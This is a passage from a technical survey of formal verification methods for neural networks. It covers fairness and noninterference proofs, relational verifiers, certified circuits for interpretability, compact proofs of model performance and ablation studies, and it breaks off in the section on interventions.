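Urban, Christakis and colleagues (2019), in *Perfectly Parallel Fairness Certification of Neural Networks*, proved a form of noninterference without using two copies of the network. They call a classifier causally fair if changing a sensitive input never changes the predicted class. The user decides which inputs are sensitive, and can include a postcode if it might be a proxy for ethnicity.

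One method works backwards from the output. For each class, it finds the region of inputs that leads to that class, then drops the sensitive input from the region's description. Suppose a network denies credit to people over 60 who request more than 10,000, and approves everyone else. Without age, the region for denial contains all amounts above 10,000 and the region for approval contains all amounts. The regions overlap above 10,000, so the decision for those amounts depends on age. They don't overlap for smaller amounts, which proves that age has no influence there.

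Finding these regions exactly could require analysing every combination of active and inactive ReLUs. Urban and colleagues' tool, LIBRA, first divides the public inputs into boxes until few ReLUs in each box have an uncertain sign. It can then analyse the boxes in parallel and skip any that are still too complex. In a constructed network with four hidden neurons, LIBRA proved that age has no influence for the lowest 54 percent of the range of loan amounts. It found an influence in the next 21 percent and skipped the top 25 percent. Urban and colleagues note that an earlier method, which gave definite guarantees for other definitions of fairness, had handled only networks with two hidden neurons.

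### Why some proofs use a confidence threshold

Athavale and colleagues wanted one definition that covers both global fairness and global robustness. Global robustness requires any two inputs that are close together, anywhere in the domain, to get the same class. Taken literally, this requirement rules out every classifier except one that gives all inputs the same class. If a network assigns two classes to a continuous range of inputs, two inputs on either side of the boundary between the classes can be arbitrarily close together.

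A network that ignores the sensitive input passes a fairness check if the public inputs are exactly equal in both runs, so fairness doesn't raise this problem in principle. In practice, however, even a tiny influence changes decisions near the boundary. Suppose a lender approves an application if p + 0.001s is at least 0.5. The lender rejects an applicant with p = 0.4995 if s = 0 but approves the same applicant if s = 1.

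The solution was to compare only pairs in which the network is confident about at least one of the two inputs. Let conf(x) be the highest probability from the softmax. For a threshold κ, the requirement is

for all x and x′ that differ only in permitted ways: if conf(x) > κ, then class(x) = class(x′).

With κ = 0.9, a network can satisfy the definition even if it approves an applicant with 85 percent confidence and rejects the same applicant with 85 percent confidence after a change of ethnicity. The threshold therefore exempts many of the people whose outcome a sensitive input is most likely to change. The definition also ignores changes in confidence that leave the class the same, as does any test that compares only classes.

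Checking the threshold requires reasoning about the softmax, which contains exponentials. Athavale and colleagues used the verifier Marabou, which is guaranteed to finish only if a network consists of straight-line pieces. They replaced the softmax with an approximation built from maximums and 35 line segments. To be sound, a proof for the real network at threshold κ needs a proof for the approximate one at κ − b, where n is the number of classes, 0.005 is the error of the line segments, and

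b = (n − 2)/(√(n − 1) + 1)² + 2 × 0.005

The value of b is 0.01 for two classes but 0.51 for ten. With ten classes, a proof for predictions with more than 90 percent confidence would have to cover every prediction above 39 percent confidence in the approximate network, so the method is much better suited to classifiers with few classes.

Athavale and colleagues trained networks with up to 50 neurons on public data sets. The next table shows their fairness results on data about credit applicants in Germany and on COMPAS, a data set about defendants' risk of reoffending.

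| Data set | Sensitive input | Threshold κ | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | Gender | 0.5 | Proved | 10 seconds |
| German credit | Age | 0.5 | Proved | 11 seconds |
| COMPAS | Gender | 0.5 | Counterexample | 7 seconds |
| COMPAS | Ethnicity | 0.5 | Counterexample | 18 seconds |
| COMPAS | Ethnicity | 0.99 | Counterexample | 26 seconds |
| COMPAS | Ethnicity | 0.999 | Proved | 171 minutes |

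The credit network has two classes, so its confidence is never below 50 percent and the proofs cover almost everyone. The one proof for COMPAS is much weaker, because it covers only predictions with more than 99.9 percent confidence. The verifier found counterexamples for gender on COMPAS at every confidence threshold. Accuracy also matters, because a network that gives everyone the same answer is perfectly fair by this definition. The credit network was 71 percent accurate.

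### Networks made of logic gates

The same properties can be easier to check in networks that use logic gates instead of weighted sums, which Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied in *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*. Each gate reads two bits and outputs one, and training chooses its operation from 16 possibilities, such as AND or XOR. The inputs must also be bits, so a number such as age is converted to bits that show which range it falls into. The gates in the last layer vote for the classes, and the winning class's share of the votes is the confidence.

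A formula in true-or-false variables, with one set of variables for each copy of the network, can then express that two runs give different classes. General-purpose SAT solvers can search for values that make the formula true. Because the network computes only with bits, the formula can match the deployed circuit exactly, whereas most verifiers model networks with real-number arithmetic and leave out the rounding that happens in deployment.

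Kresse and colleagues trained networks with three layers of 50 to 300 gates on five data sets, including German credit and COMPAS. On one of their largest COMPAS networks, every fairness query took less than 10 seconds. They also searched for the lowest confidence threshold at which each network is fair with respect to gender or ethnicity, with a limit of eight hours. The search succeeded for all the networks except those with more than 100 gates per layer on German credit, the data set with the most input features. A network whose confidence never reached the threshold would count as fair trivially, so Kresse and colleagues checked that at least one input reaches each threshold they found.

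### Proofs for one applicant at a time

Verification takes much less work if the public inputs are fixed. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that can take one person's record, let the sensitive input vary and check whether the predicted class stays the same. On two networks trained on US census data about income, with 24 and 50 hidden neurons, it certified 89 and 87 percent of the records respectively, in less than a second each.

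These certificates cover only people in the sample. If the sensitive input has only two possible values, one person can also be checked without a solver by running the network once with each value. A verifier becomes useful when other inputs may vary too. When Tumlin and colleagues let the non-sensitive inputs vary within a distance of 0.10, the share of certified records fell to 22 percent for the smaller network and 27 percent for the larger one. The average time for the larger network rose from 0.7 to 99 seconds per record.

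### Tracking the difference between two runs

Bounding each copy separately loses information, as the example with the range [1, 2] shows. Some verifiers therefore also bound the difference between matching neurons in the two copies. Before the first layer, the difference is 0 for every public input. The difference between two matching weighted sums is the weighted sum of their input differences, because the constant terms cancel. If the inputs to a ReLU differ by d, its outputs differ by an amount between 0 and d.

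This last step causes an error if the sign of d is uncertain. If d lies between −1 and 1, the tightest straight-line bounds on the output difference are (d − 1)/2 and (d + 1)/2. At d = 0, these bounds allow differences from −½ to ½, although the true difference is 0. If a verifier treats d ≥ 0 as a separate case, the output difference lies between 0 and d, which are already straight lines.

In *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present SABRE, a verifier that splits cases by the sign of such differences instead of the sign of each ReLU's input. They tested it on 817 global robustness problems, in which the verifier must decide whether two inputs at most ε apart always give outputs at most δ apart. The problems involve handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR), traffic signs (GTSRB) and ACAS Xu, a family of small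 networks that advise pilots on avoiding other aircraft. Time limits ranged from 7 minutes to 2 hours per problem.

SABRE first tries RaVeN, an earlier method that tracks differences but does not split cases. The last two columns show how many further problems each way of splitting solved, with the final column giving the better of two methods that split on individual ReLUs.

| Networks | Neurons | Problems | Solved by RaVeN | Added by splitting on differences | Added by splitting on ReLUs |
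|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 305 | 230 | 42 | 67 | 12 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 1,034 | 156 | 31 | 54 | 27 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 9,518 | 156 | 23 | 27 | 8 |
| CIFAR | 4,862 | 158 | 10 | 23 | 31 |
| GTSRB | 6,287 | 117 | 9 | 33 | 24 |

Together, RaVeN and SABRE solved 319 of the 817 problems, or 39 percent. Splitting on differences did better everywhere except on CIFAR, where more ReLUs had an uncertain sign. SABRE is also incomplete, because knowing the sign of a difference doesn't make the ReLUs linear.

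For the image networks, a "global" proof covers only pairs of inputs within a small box around one example image. On MNIST and CIFAR, the box lets each pixel change by between 2/256 and 12/256 of the full brightness range.

Noninterference differs from these problems because it keeps some inputs equal in both runs. An experiment by Fukuda and colleagues suggests this would help. SABRE solved 41 of 45 problems when only an eighth of the inputs could vary, compared with 24 when they all could. On average, 17 of the 2,068 ReLUs had an uncertain sign when an eighth of the inputs could vary, and 406 did when they all could. However, the variations were small in both cases, and a secret input that can take any value in its range could leave many more signs uncertain.

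### The influence of a single training record

A source can also be one record in the training data. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen consider a company that trains a classifier on personal data and lets outsiders see only the predicted class. They ask for which inputs the class would stay the same if any one record were left out of training. The two runs being compared include training, as in Tiwari and colleagues' definition of noninterference. Training has to be deterministic here, so both runs must use the same random seed.

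A direct comparison would need one network trained on the full data set and another for each missing record, often several thousand in total. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen train all these networks, but their tool, LUCID, does not run them all for each query. It calculates a bound β for each class. If the full network predicts that class with a score more than β above the next highest, every other network predicts the same class, so leaving out any single record would not have changed the answer.

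To find β, LUCID combines each group of similar networks into a hyper-network, which has an interval in place of each weight. For example, if a weight is 0.50 in one network and 0.52 in another, the hyper-network uses [0.50, 0.52]. The solver then searches for the input on which the original network is most confident but the hyper-network may still disagree. If the intervals are too wide to give a useful bound, LUCID splits the group into smaller ones.

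It also helps to limit how far matching neurons in the original network and the hyper-network can differ. On one network that detects Twitter spam accounts, a version of LUCID without these limits ran for its full eight hours and reached a bound of 1.62 for one class. Adding the limits gave a tighter bound of 1.22 in 11 minutes. With group splitting as well, the bound fell to 0.46 after about four and a half hours.

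When an input's margin is too small, LUCID chooses the answer at random. A setting controls how much influence a record may have. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen tested LUCID on four data sets, using fully connected networks with 100 to 200 hidden neurons and small convolutional networks. At the strictest setting, which allows no influence, accuracy fell by 1.4 percent on average. Calculating the bounds took 4.8 hours per network on average, but each answer then took 0.16 milliseconds. Running every query through all the networks would have reduced accuracy by 0.12 percent, but each answer would have taken about 25 seconds.

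The guarantee covers only one record at a time in one particular data set, so two records together could still change an answer. The bounds also come from the training data, so removing a record and recalculating the bounds could change which queries get a random answer.

### Training a network so that a proof succeeds

If a verifier finds a counterexample, a developer may want to change the network. *SMiLE* (Francobaldi, Lombardi and Lodi, 2025) describes a design that makes such proofs easier and a training method that aims to make them succeed. The design adds two simple functions that bound a complex network's internal result from below and above. A simple output layer then turns the bounded result into the answer.

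Suppose the lower limit is p, the upper limit is p + 0.1 and the output layer changes nothing. The output then lies between p and p + 0.1, whatever the complex part computes from p and s. Changing s can therefore move the output by at most 0.1, so the network satisfies approximate noninterference with δ = 0.1, and we can prove this without analyzing the complex part.

In SMiLE, training determines the limits. A solver searches for pairs of inputs that could violate the property, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to remove each violation. If the solver proves that no such pair remains, the property holds for the whole domain. Francobaldi and colleagues achieved this for fairness on three data sets, for robustness on MNIST and for monotonicity, meaning that raising a chosen input never lowers the output. The solver considers every value between the limits, including values that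 the complex part never produces, so training may restrict the network more than the property requires.

### What verifiers can handle in 2026

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, compared 13 tools on 30 sets of problems. α,β-CROWN came first. The networks varied greatly in size:

- The ACAS Xu networks have 13,000 parameters (weights and biases) and five inputs.
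- The classifiers for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, have 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters.
- VGG16, a large image classifier, has 138 million.
- Two small vision transformers, which use attention to classify images, have 68,000 to 76,000.

Verifiers can't necessarily answer every question about a network that appears in the competition. Many of the competition's problems concern small changes to one image, which leave most ReLU inputs with a fixed sign. Even a small network can be difficult to verify over a large input region. The exact method in Tumlin and colleagues' tool reached the 15-minute limit on nine of 20 problems about one ACAS Xu property.

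Two-run properties are newer to the competition and involve smaller networks. The 2026 edition added two sets of 50 problems that test relations between runs or between networks from the ACAS Xu family, with an average time limit of about 100 seconds per problem. Athavale and colleagues proved global fairness for networks of up to 50 neurons, and Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen's proofs about training records covered networks of up to 200 neurons.

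Memory is another limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculate that the weights of a single layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 neurons occupy about 4 gigabytes. Calculating bounds for a network with this layer used almost 27 gigabytes on one graphics processor. Splitting the work between two processors halved the memory each needed, but in deeper networks it made the bounds much looser. A second method, which divides only the stored weights, left the bounds unchanged and completed a proof for one of the CIFAR-100 networks. However, it doesn't divide the adjustable slopes for each ReLU, which take up most of the memory during branch and bound.

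A proof is also only as reliable as the verifier that produced it. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one. But the judges usually don't know the right answer in advance, so a false proof may go unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample. Two researchers created the second-placed tool, Vibecheck, in two months with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code.

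These methods still cannot handle language models. The smallest model in Russinovich's masking experiments has 0.5 billion parameters, more than three times as many as VGG16. Tumlin and colleagues' tool does not yet support attention. α,β-CROWN does, but its bounds must cover the softmax and the products of varying numbers inside each attention head, as well as the ReLUs or similar functions in the MLPs.

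## Solver proofs about neurons, filters and circuits

A solver can also prove that a component inside a network has no influence on the output. The simplest proofs cover single neurons that never switch on, and harder ones cover all the components outside a circuit at once.

### Neurons that never switch on

If the weighted sum z entering a ReLU neuron is never positive on the domain, the neuron always outputs 0 there, and we can delete it without changing any output on that domain. This proves that ablating the neuron to 0 (claim (a)) or patching it (claim (b)) changes nothing, but not that the output would stay the same whatever value the neuron took (claim (c)).

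In the first layer, we find the largest possible z by setting each input with a positive weight to its maximum and each input with a negative weight to its minimum. In later layers, the largest z depends on which combinations of values the earlier layers can produce. Suppose x lies between 0 and 1, the first layer computes h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(1 − x), and a neuron in the second layer computes ReLU(z), where z = h₁ + h₂ − 1.5. Since h₁ and h₂ can each reach 1, interval bounds allow z to be as high as 0.5. But h₁ + h₂ always equals 1, so z is always −0.5 and the neuron never switches on.

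Serra, Kumar and Ramalingam (2020), in *Lossless Compression of Deep Neural Networks*, used a general-purpose solver to find neurons that never switch on. The solver maximises each neuron's weighted sum, using a 0-or-1 variable to record whether each earlier ReLU is on. It can stop as soon as it finds an upper bound below 0 or an input that switches the neuron on. The search covered every image with pixel values between 0 and 1, including random noise.

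The networks had two hidden layers and classified MNIST handwritten digits. The next table shows the averages for networks with 100 neurons per layer. The ℓ1 penalty is a training term that discourages large weights.

| Strength of ℓ1 penalty | Accuracy | Neurons removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.00% | 0% |
| 0.0001 | 98.14% | 15% |
| 0.0005 | 97.14% | 31% |

The penalty makes a neuron's weights much smaller than its bias, so a neuron with a negative bias may stay off for every image. In narrower networks, the solver removed 8 to 29 percent of the neurons when training included a penalty and none when it didn't.

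The solver also found neurons that are always on. Such a neuron influences the output, but other neurons in its layer can sometimes replace it. For x ≥ 0, let h₁ = ReLU(x + 1) and h₂ = ReLU(2x + 3). Then h₂ = 2h₁ + 1, so we can delete h₂ if we adjust the next layer's weights and biases. Being able to delete h₂ this way doesn't prove that it had no influence, because setting it to a constant without the adjustment could change the output. In the 2020 experiments, all the compression came from neurons that are always off.

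Proving that a neuron never switches on is harder than disproving it, because one input is enough to disprove it. Serra, Kumar and colleagues (2021) used this difference to save computation in *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability*. They first ran the training images through the network and set aside every neuron that was on for some images and off for others. A single solver run then searched for inputs that put the remaining neurons into a state not yet seen. Once the solver proved that no such input was left, every neuron not yet set aside was known to be always on or always off. The median speed-up over the 2020 method was 83-fold on MNIST and 183-fold on CIFAR-10.

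This made it possible to compress networks with two layers of 800 neurons or five layers of 100. With a penalty that didn't reduce accuracy, about 20 percent of the neurons and 40 percent of the connections could be removed from sufficiently large MNIST networks, and up to 56 percent of the connections from CIFAR-10 networks. Without a penalty, the savings were negligible. The solver also can't handle very large networks.

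Someone relying on the training images alone would have removed more neurons. On average, 32 percent of the neurons in the MNIST networks and 41 percent in the CIFAR-10 networks never changed state on those images. About 1 percent of those neurons did change state on the test images. That error rate may be acceptable when the goal is to save memory, but an attacker can choose images unlike any in either set.

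The size of a weight is also a poor guide to its influence. Engineers often shrink a network by deleting the connections with the smallest weights. Serra and colleagues found that some connections to permanently inactive neurons had weights so large that this method would keep them until it had deleted about 99 percent of the network.

Later work has mostly used inactive neurons to speed up other proofs. *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction* (2023) describes deleting inactive neurons and merging active ones before running a verifier. *Fast SDP certification of neural networks* (2026) notes that more than half the neurons in common vision networks can be inactive, and that many stay inactive when the input changes slightly. A verifier can leave these neurons out of a proof about a small region around one image, although they may affect the output for other images.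 *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) describes also removing neurons that are almost always off, so the smaller network only approximates the original.

Like most verifier proofs, these ignore rounding. In an example from *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (2026), merging neurons that are always on leaves every score unchanged in exact arithmetic, but the computed scores differ by about 0.00003. Rounding matters less when deleting an inactive neuron, because this removes only zeros from later sums. The rounded result can change only if the computer also adds the remaining numbers in a different order.

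### Two properties of a circuit

Most useful neurons switch on for some inputs, so researchers who propose a circuit need another way to show that the components outside it are unimportant. Hadad and colleagues define two properties that a verifier can check. Let f(x) be the network's output. Let f_C(x | α) be the output when the components in circuit C compute as usual and all others have the fixed values α. Let Z be a region of inputs, such as all images within a small distance of a photograph.

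- Input robustness uses one fixed α, such as all zeros. It requires |f_C(z | α) − f(z)| ≤ δ for every z in Z.
- Patching robustness uses a list of inputs x₁, …, x_k. It requires |f_C(x_j | α) − f(x_j)| ≤ δ for every listed input x_j and every α that some input in Z produces.

For example, let f = h₁ + 0.1h₂, where h₁ and h₂ both equal x, and let Z contain all numbers from 0 to 1. The circuit contains only h₁. For any input z in Z, the circuit with h₂ set to 0 outputs z and the full network outputs 1.1z. These differ by at most 0.1, so input robustness holds with δ = 0.1. For patching robustness, take the single listed input x = 0.5, where the network outputs 0.55. Patching h₂ with any value from 0 to 1 gives an output between 0.5 and 0.6, which is within 0.05 of the original, so the property holds with δ = 0.05.

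To check input robustness, Hadad and colleagues place the full network beside the circuit, with the circuit's missing components set to the values α. Both receive the same input z, and the verifier searches the input set Z for a z at which their outputs differ by more than δ. Self-composition instead pairs two identical copies of a program and gives them different inputs.

For patching robustness, the halves have separate inputs:

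```
first half:    z    ->  full network  ->  values outside C

|

v
second half:   x_j  ->  circuit C, with those values  ->  output
```

The first half may receive any z in Z. Every missing component in the second half copies its value from the matching component in the first half. The verifier searches for a z that moves the second half's output more than δ away from f(x_j).

Patching robustness is a form of approximate noninterference. The listed input x_j is public, and the other input, z, is secret and can affect the output only through the components outside the circuit. If patching robustness holds, any two choices of z give outputs within δ of f(x_j), so the outputs are within 2δ of each other. In the example, where δ = 0.05, z = 0 and z = 1 give 0.5 and 0.6, which differ by exactly 2δ. Conversely, if Z contains x_j and changing z never moves the output by more than δ, the circuit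 is patching-robust with tolerance δ, because z = x_j reproduces the network's normal output.

This guarantee covers only the listed inputs. Hadad and colleagues mostly used three images per circuit, and the components outside the circuit may affect the network's output on other images.

### Certified circuits in small vision networks

Hadad and colleagues searched for circuits by starting with the full network and trying to remove one component at a time, from the last layer to the first. They left a component out if the smaller circuit still passed a test. In the conventional search they tested the circuit only on the sample images, while in the certified search they ran the verifier α,β-CROWN at every step.

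The experiments used four small networks. The MNIST network has 24 hidden neurons and 10 outputs. In the other three, the components are convolutional filters, each of which applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image. The CIFAR-10 network has 72 filters, and the GTSRB traffic-sign network has 48. TaxiNet, which predicts control values for a taxiing aircraft from pictures of a runway, has eight filters.

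The next table shows the results for input robustness, with the missing components set to 0.

| Network | Sampled circuits that held over the region | Average size, sampled | Average size, certified | Average time to certify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| MNIST | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

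The conventional search took less than a third of a second on average. All the certified circuits held over the region, as expected, because the search selected them with the same test. The sampled circuits' failure rate and the difference in size are more informative. On average, the certified circuits needed only about one to three more components than the sampled ones.

For patching robustness, Hadad and colleagues compared certified circuits with circuits they found by setting the missing components to 0 or to their averages.

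| Network | Held, found with zeros | Held, found with averages | Size, zeros | Size, averages | Size, certified | Average time to certify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.4% | 33.3% | 65.1 | 64.1 | 65.6 | 90 minutes |
| MNIST | 58.0% | 55.7% | 20.0 | 19.2 | 17.0 | 12 minutes |
| GTSRB | 38.0% | 40.5% | 32.6 | 33.4 | 34.3 | 48 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 57.1% | 63.3% | 5.8 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 3 minutes |

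Again, all the certified circuits held. The percentages exclude cases where the verifier timed out, which were 31 percent for CIFAR-10. The certified CIFAR-10 circuits contain about 66 of the 72 filters, so each proof rules out influence for only about six filters. On MNIST, the certified circuits were smaller than the others. This is probably because a nearby image gives most neurons almost the same values as the original, so patching in those values often does less damage than setting the neurons to 0.

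The results depend heavily on the size of the region. In the MNIST tests, each pixel could change by 1 percent of the full brightness range. When Hadad and colleagues raised this to 5 percent, no sampled circuit was input-robust, and the certified circuits grew to about 29 neurons, most of the network.

For the three classifiers, the main tests also bound only the score of the correct class. They don't limit the other classes' scores, so a certified circuit might predict a different class from the full network. A further test on MNIST required all ten scores to stay within 4 of the original. Only 6 percent of the sampled circuits passed, and the certified circuits grew from 16 to 28 neurons.

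### Components that matter only in combination

A network can contain several circuits that each produce the right output. Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with a network whose inputs, x₁ and x₂, are bits. The operation XOR, written ⊕, gives 1 if exactly one of two bits is 1, so x ⊕ x is always 0. The network has six components:

v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂ = 0

The output is the XOR of all six. Since v₂ cancels v₃ and v₄ cancels v₅, the network always outputs x₂. If we remove components by setting them to 0, each of these circuits also outputs x₂:

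| Circuit | Calculation | What else we can remove |
|---|---|---|
| v₁ | x₂ | Nothing |
| v₂, v₄ | x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) = x₂ | Nothing |
| v₁, v₂, v₃ | x₂ ⊕ x₁ ⊕ x₁ = x₂ | v₂ and v₃ together, but no single component |

The first two circuits share no components. We can remove everything except v₁, or everything except v₂ and v₄, but if we do both, nothing remains and the output is always 0. So proving that each of two sets of components can be removed doesn't prove that both can be removed together. The same can happen with single components. Let y = max(h₁, h₂), where h₁ and h₂ both equal x and x lies between 0 and 1. Setting either component to 0 leaves y = x, but setting both to 0 gives y = 0.

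The third circuit has the opposite problem, because we can remove v₂ and v₃ together but neither alone. Pairs like this can make a search that removes one component at a time stop too early. Starting from the full network, the search can remove v₆ but then stops, because removing any one of the other five components changes the output. A reader could wrongly conclude that the network needs all five, although v₁ alone is enough.

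Patching doesn't remove the ambiguity. The components outside the second circuit are v₁, v₃, v₅ and v₆, and their XOR is always 0. If we patch all four with their values from any other single input, the output is still x₂, so patching robustness holds with δ = 0 and the set as a whole has no influence. But if we patch only v₁, using an input with a different x₂, the output flips, so v₁ does have influence on its own.

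The search is more reliable if the test is monotonic, which Hadad and colleagues define to mean that adding components to a valid circuit can never make it fail. The test that sets components to 0 isn't monotonic here, because v₁ alone passes but v₁ and v₂ together fail by outputting x₂ ⊕ x₁. With a monotonic test, the one-at-a-time search always ends at a circuit from which we can't remove any further set of components, however large. To see why, suppose the final circuit contained a smaller valid circuit that lacked one of its components, c. When the search tried to remove c, everything in the smaller circuit was still present, so the test would have passed and the search would have removed c.

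Hadad and colleagues prove that checking input and patching robustness together is monotonic under two conditions. First, the region that supplies the patched values must include the region of inputs. Second, if one input gives some components the values α and another gives other components the values β, a single input must be able to produce both at once. When both conditions hold, the test already covers every combination of values that adding a component to the circuit can create.

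The XOR network violates the second condition because v₂ always equals v₃. We could change the test to patch each outside component independently. Any of v₁ to v₅ could then flip the output, so a valid circuit could leave out only v₆. This stricter test gives a single answer, but the circuit is larger. In trained networks, neurons share inputs and their values rarely vary independently. Hadad and colleagues don't show that the second condition holds for the MNIST network in their experiments on minimal circuits.

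A monotonic test also helps to find the smallest valid circuit. If removing a set of components breaks the full network, every valid circuit must contain at least one member of that set. The smallest group with a member from every such set is the smallest valid circuit. For the MNIST network, Hadad and colleagues checked all 6,579 sets of up to three components. Stopping at three gives only a lower limit on the circuit's size, but in some runs the one-at-a-time search had already found a circuit of that size.

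### Proofs about one layer of a language model

Verifiers can't yet check these properties for a whole language model, but they can check them for parts of one. A neuron in a language model often responds to many unrelated things, so researchers train a stand-in network with features that are easier to label, only a few of which are active at a time. Two such stand-ins are the transcoder, which approximates the output of an MLP layer, and the sparse autoencoder, which reconstructs the residual stream at one layer.

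If a feature seems to have no influence in the stand-in, the same may not be true of the model. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a verifier to bound the difference between the two over a region that covers replacing words with synonyms. Such a bound lets us transfer a claim from the stand-in to the model. Let M be an MLP layer and T its transcoder, and suppose each entry of their outputs differs by at most δ throughout the region. If T gives the same output for two inputs a and b in the region, then for each entry

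|M(a) − M(b)| ≤ |M(a) − T(a)| + |T(b) − M(b)| ≤ 2δ

For GPT-2, an early language model, δ is too large for this to prove much. At layer 1, Ladner and Althoff proved that the sparse autoencoder's error stays below 1, but swapping synonyms changed the model's own residual stream by similar amounts. The proven bounds were larger in later layers and generally larger for transcoders. Direct searches for bad inputs also found growing errors, so loose bounds don't fully explain the growth.

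Training the layer-6 autoencoder to reduce the verifier's bound lowered it by about 90 percent, but only two or three of a sentence's 20 strongest features provably stayed in the top 20 after word changes. Each proof also starts from a region around the values observed at one layer. It doesn't cover the earlier layers that turn a prompt into those values or the later ones that turn them into an answer.

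Other researchers have certified different properties of individual parts of a network. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves properties of attention, such as which positions continue to receive the most, over a bounded set of changes to the input. *BlockCert* (2025) describes machine-checkable certificates for individual transformer blocks. The certificates' error figures come from recorded prompts, so they don't limit the error on other prompts.

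### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

An explanation of how a network works can also shorten a proof about it. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using a task small enough to check completely. The input is four whole numbers from 0 to 63, and the correct output is the largest. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, which averaged 99.92 percent accuracy.

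There are 64⁴ possible inputs (about 17 million), so running a model on all of them proves its exact accuracy. This takes about 2⁴⁷ operations (140 trillion). A compact proof instead combines a shorter calculation on the weights with a theorem that the result never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of operations it takes.

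In the trained models, the attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the next smaller one, so the largest number in the input gets most of the attention. The head then copies the numbers it attends to into the output scores. The order of the numbers hardly matters, and neither does the direct path, through which the last number reaches the output without passing through attention.

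| Method | Operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also group small numbers and bound some parts separately | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The second method works because attention computes a weighted average. Suppose the largest number is 50, the last is 20 and the other two are 10 and 30. If the model is right on all the related inputs that contain only one of 10 and 30, it is also right when both are present. The third method also relies on attention rising steadily with the size of a number. It groups all sufficiently small numbers together and assumes the worst one in the group.

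Most of the lost accuracy comes from parts of the model that the explanation treats as unimportant. Gross and colleagues set the part of attention that depends on position to 0, and average accuracy stayed at 99.9 percent. A proof can't rely on this experiment, because the real model doesn't set that part to 0. The proof has to assume that the part takes its most harmful possible value, a method they call pessimal ablation. In effect, the proof needs approximate noninterference for that part, with a δ small enough that the right answer still has the highest score.

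Calculating the part's effect on every input could give a small δ, but a compact proof is meant to avoid that work. Methods that need less computation bound several parts separately, so they can miss a cancellation, as interval bounds do. Suppose two parts add y and −y + e to a score, where y lies between 0 and 10 and e between −0.1 and 0.1. Their sum is e, which is at least −0.1, but bounding the parts separately gives a lower bound of 0 − 10.1 = −10.1. Gross and colleagues reduce this problem by moving the average of the second part, here −y, into the first part before taking the worst case. In the third method, this step raised the guaranteed accuracy from 35 to 70 percent.

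Small errors can also build up when matrices are multiplied. The attention scores depend on a product of four matrices, in which one simple pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next. Approximating the product by this pattern causes little error. But if a proof approximates each matrix separately, it must assume that the four leftover errors combine in the worst way. The resulting bound is orders of magnitude larger than the true error, which is too large to be useful. For example, 1,000 errors of size 0.01 typically add up to about 0.3 if their signs are random, but to 10 in the worst case.

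The direct path contributes almost nothing to the answer, but bounding it loosely can make a proof's guarantee useless. When Gross and colleagues approximated this path and used a cruder bound for the remainder, the guaranteed accuracy fell from 63 percent to 0.0003 percent.

These proofs had to be designed by hand for one kind of model and one task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to build them from a crosscoder, a stand-in that uses one set of features to represent the activations of many layers. The proof follows the error from layer to layer. If εₗ₋₁ bounds the error before layer l, the layer can stretch a difference by at most a factor K, and the stand-in adds a new error of at most e, then

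εₗ = K · εₗ₋₁ + e

With K = 10, e = 0.1 and no error at the start, the bound is 0.1 after one layer, 1.1 after two and 111.1 after four. The experiments used a 33-million-parameter language model that writes simple stories. The method gave a useful bound for a single MLP layer but not for the whole model.

Part of the new error arises when several features affect the same neuron. A training penalty raised the strongest feature's average share of a neuron's input from 30 to 80 percent, while the crosscoder's reconstruction error rose by 20 percent. The features are then easier to analyse separately, but the bounds for the whole model remain too loose. Gross and colleagues suggest estimating how errors typically combine instead of assuming the worst case, but the result would lack the certainty of a proof.

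## What interventions and sampling can establish

Solvers can't yet handle whole language models, but researchers can change an input or overwrite a component's activation, run the model again and compare the outputs. If two runs that differ only in the source give different outputs, noninterference is false. If the outputs match, the change had no effect on the output in those runs, but any wider conclusion depends on the choice of inputs and replacement values.

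### Null results from ablation

If a researcher sets an attention head to 0 on 200 prompts and no answer changes, the head could still affect the answer to the next prompt. Similarly, some of the neurons that Serra and colleagues studied changed state only on the test images.

The replacement value can also mislead. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that judge whether a statement is true or false. They paired each statement with a partner that differs in one fact and has the opposite answer. If a neuron's activation is a on the statement and a′ on the partner, let m be the midpoint and Δ = a′ − a. Replacing the activation with v then gives a "dose" of

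λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

At λ = 1 the neuron has its normal value, at λ = −1 it has the partner's value, and at λ = 0 it favours neither answer.

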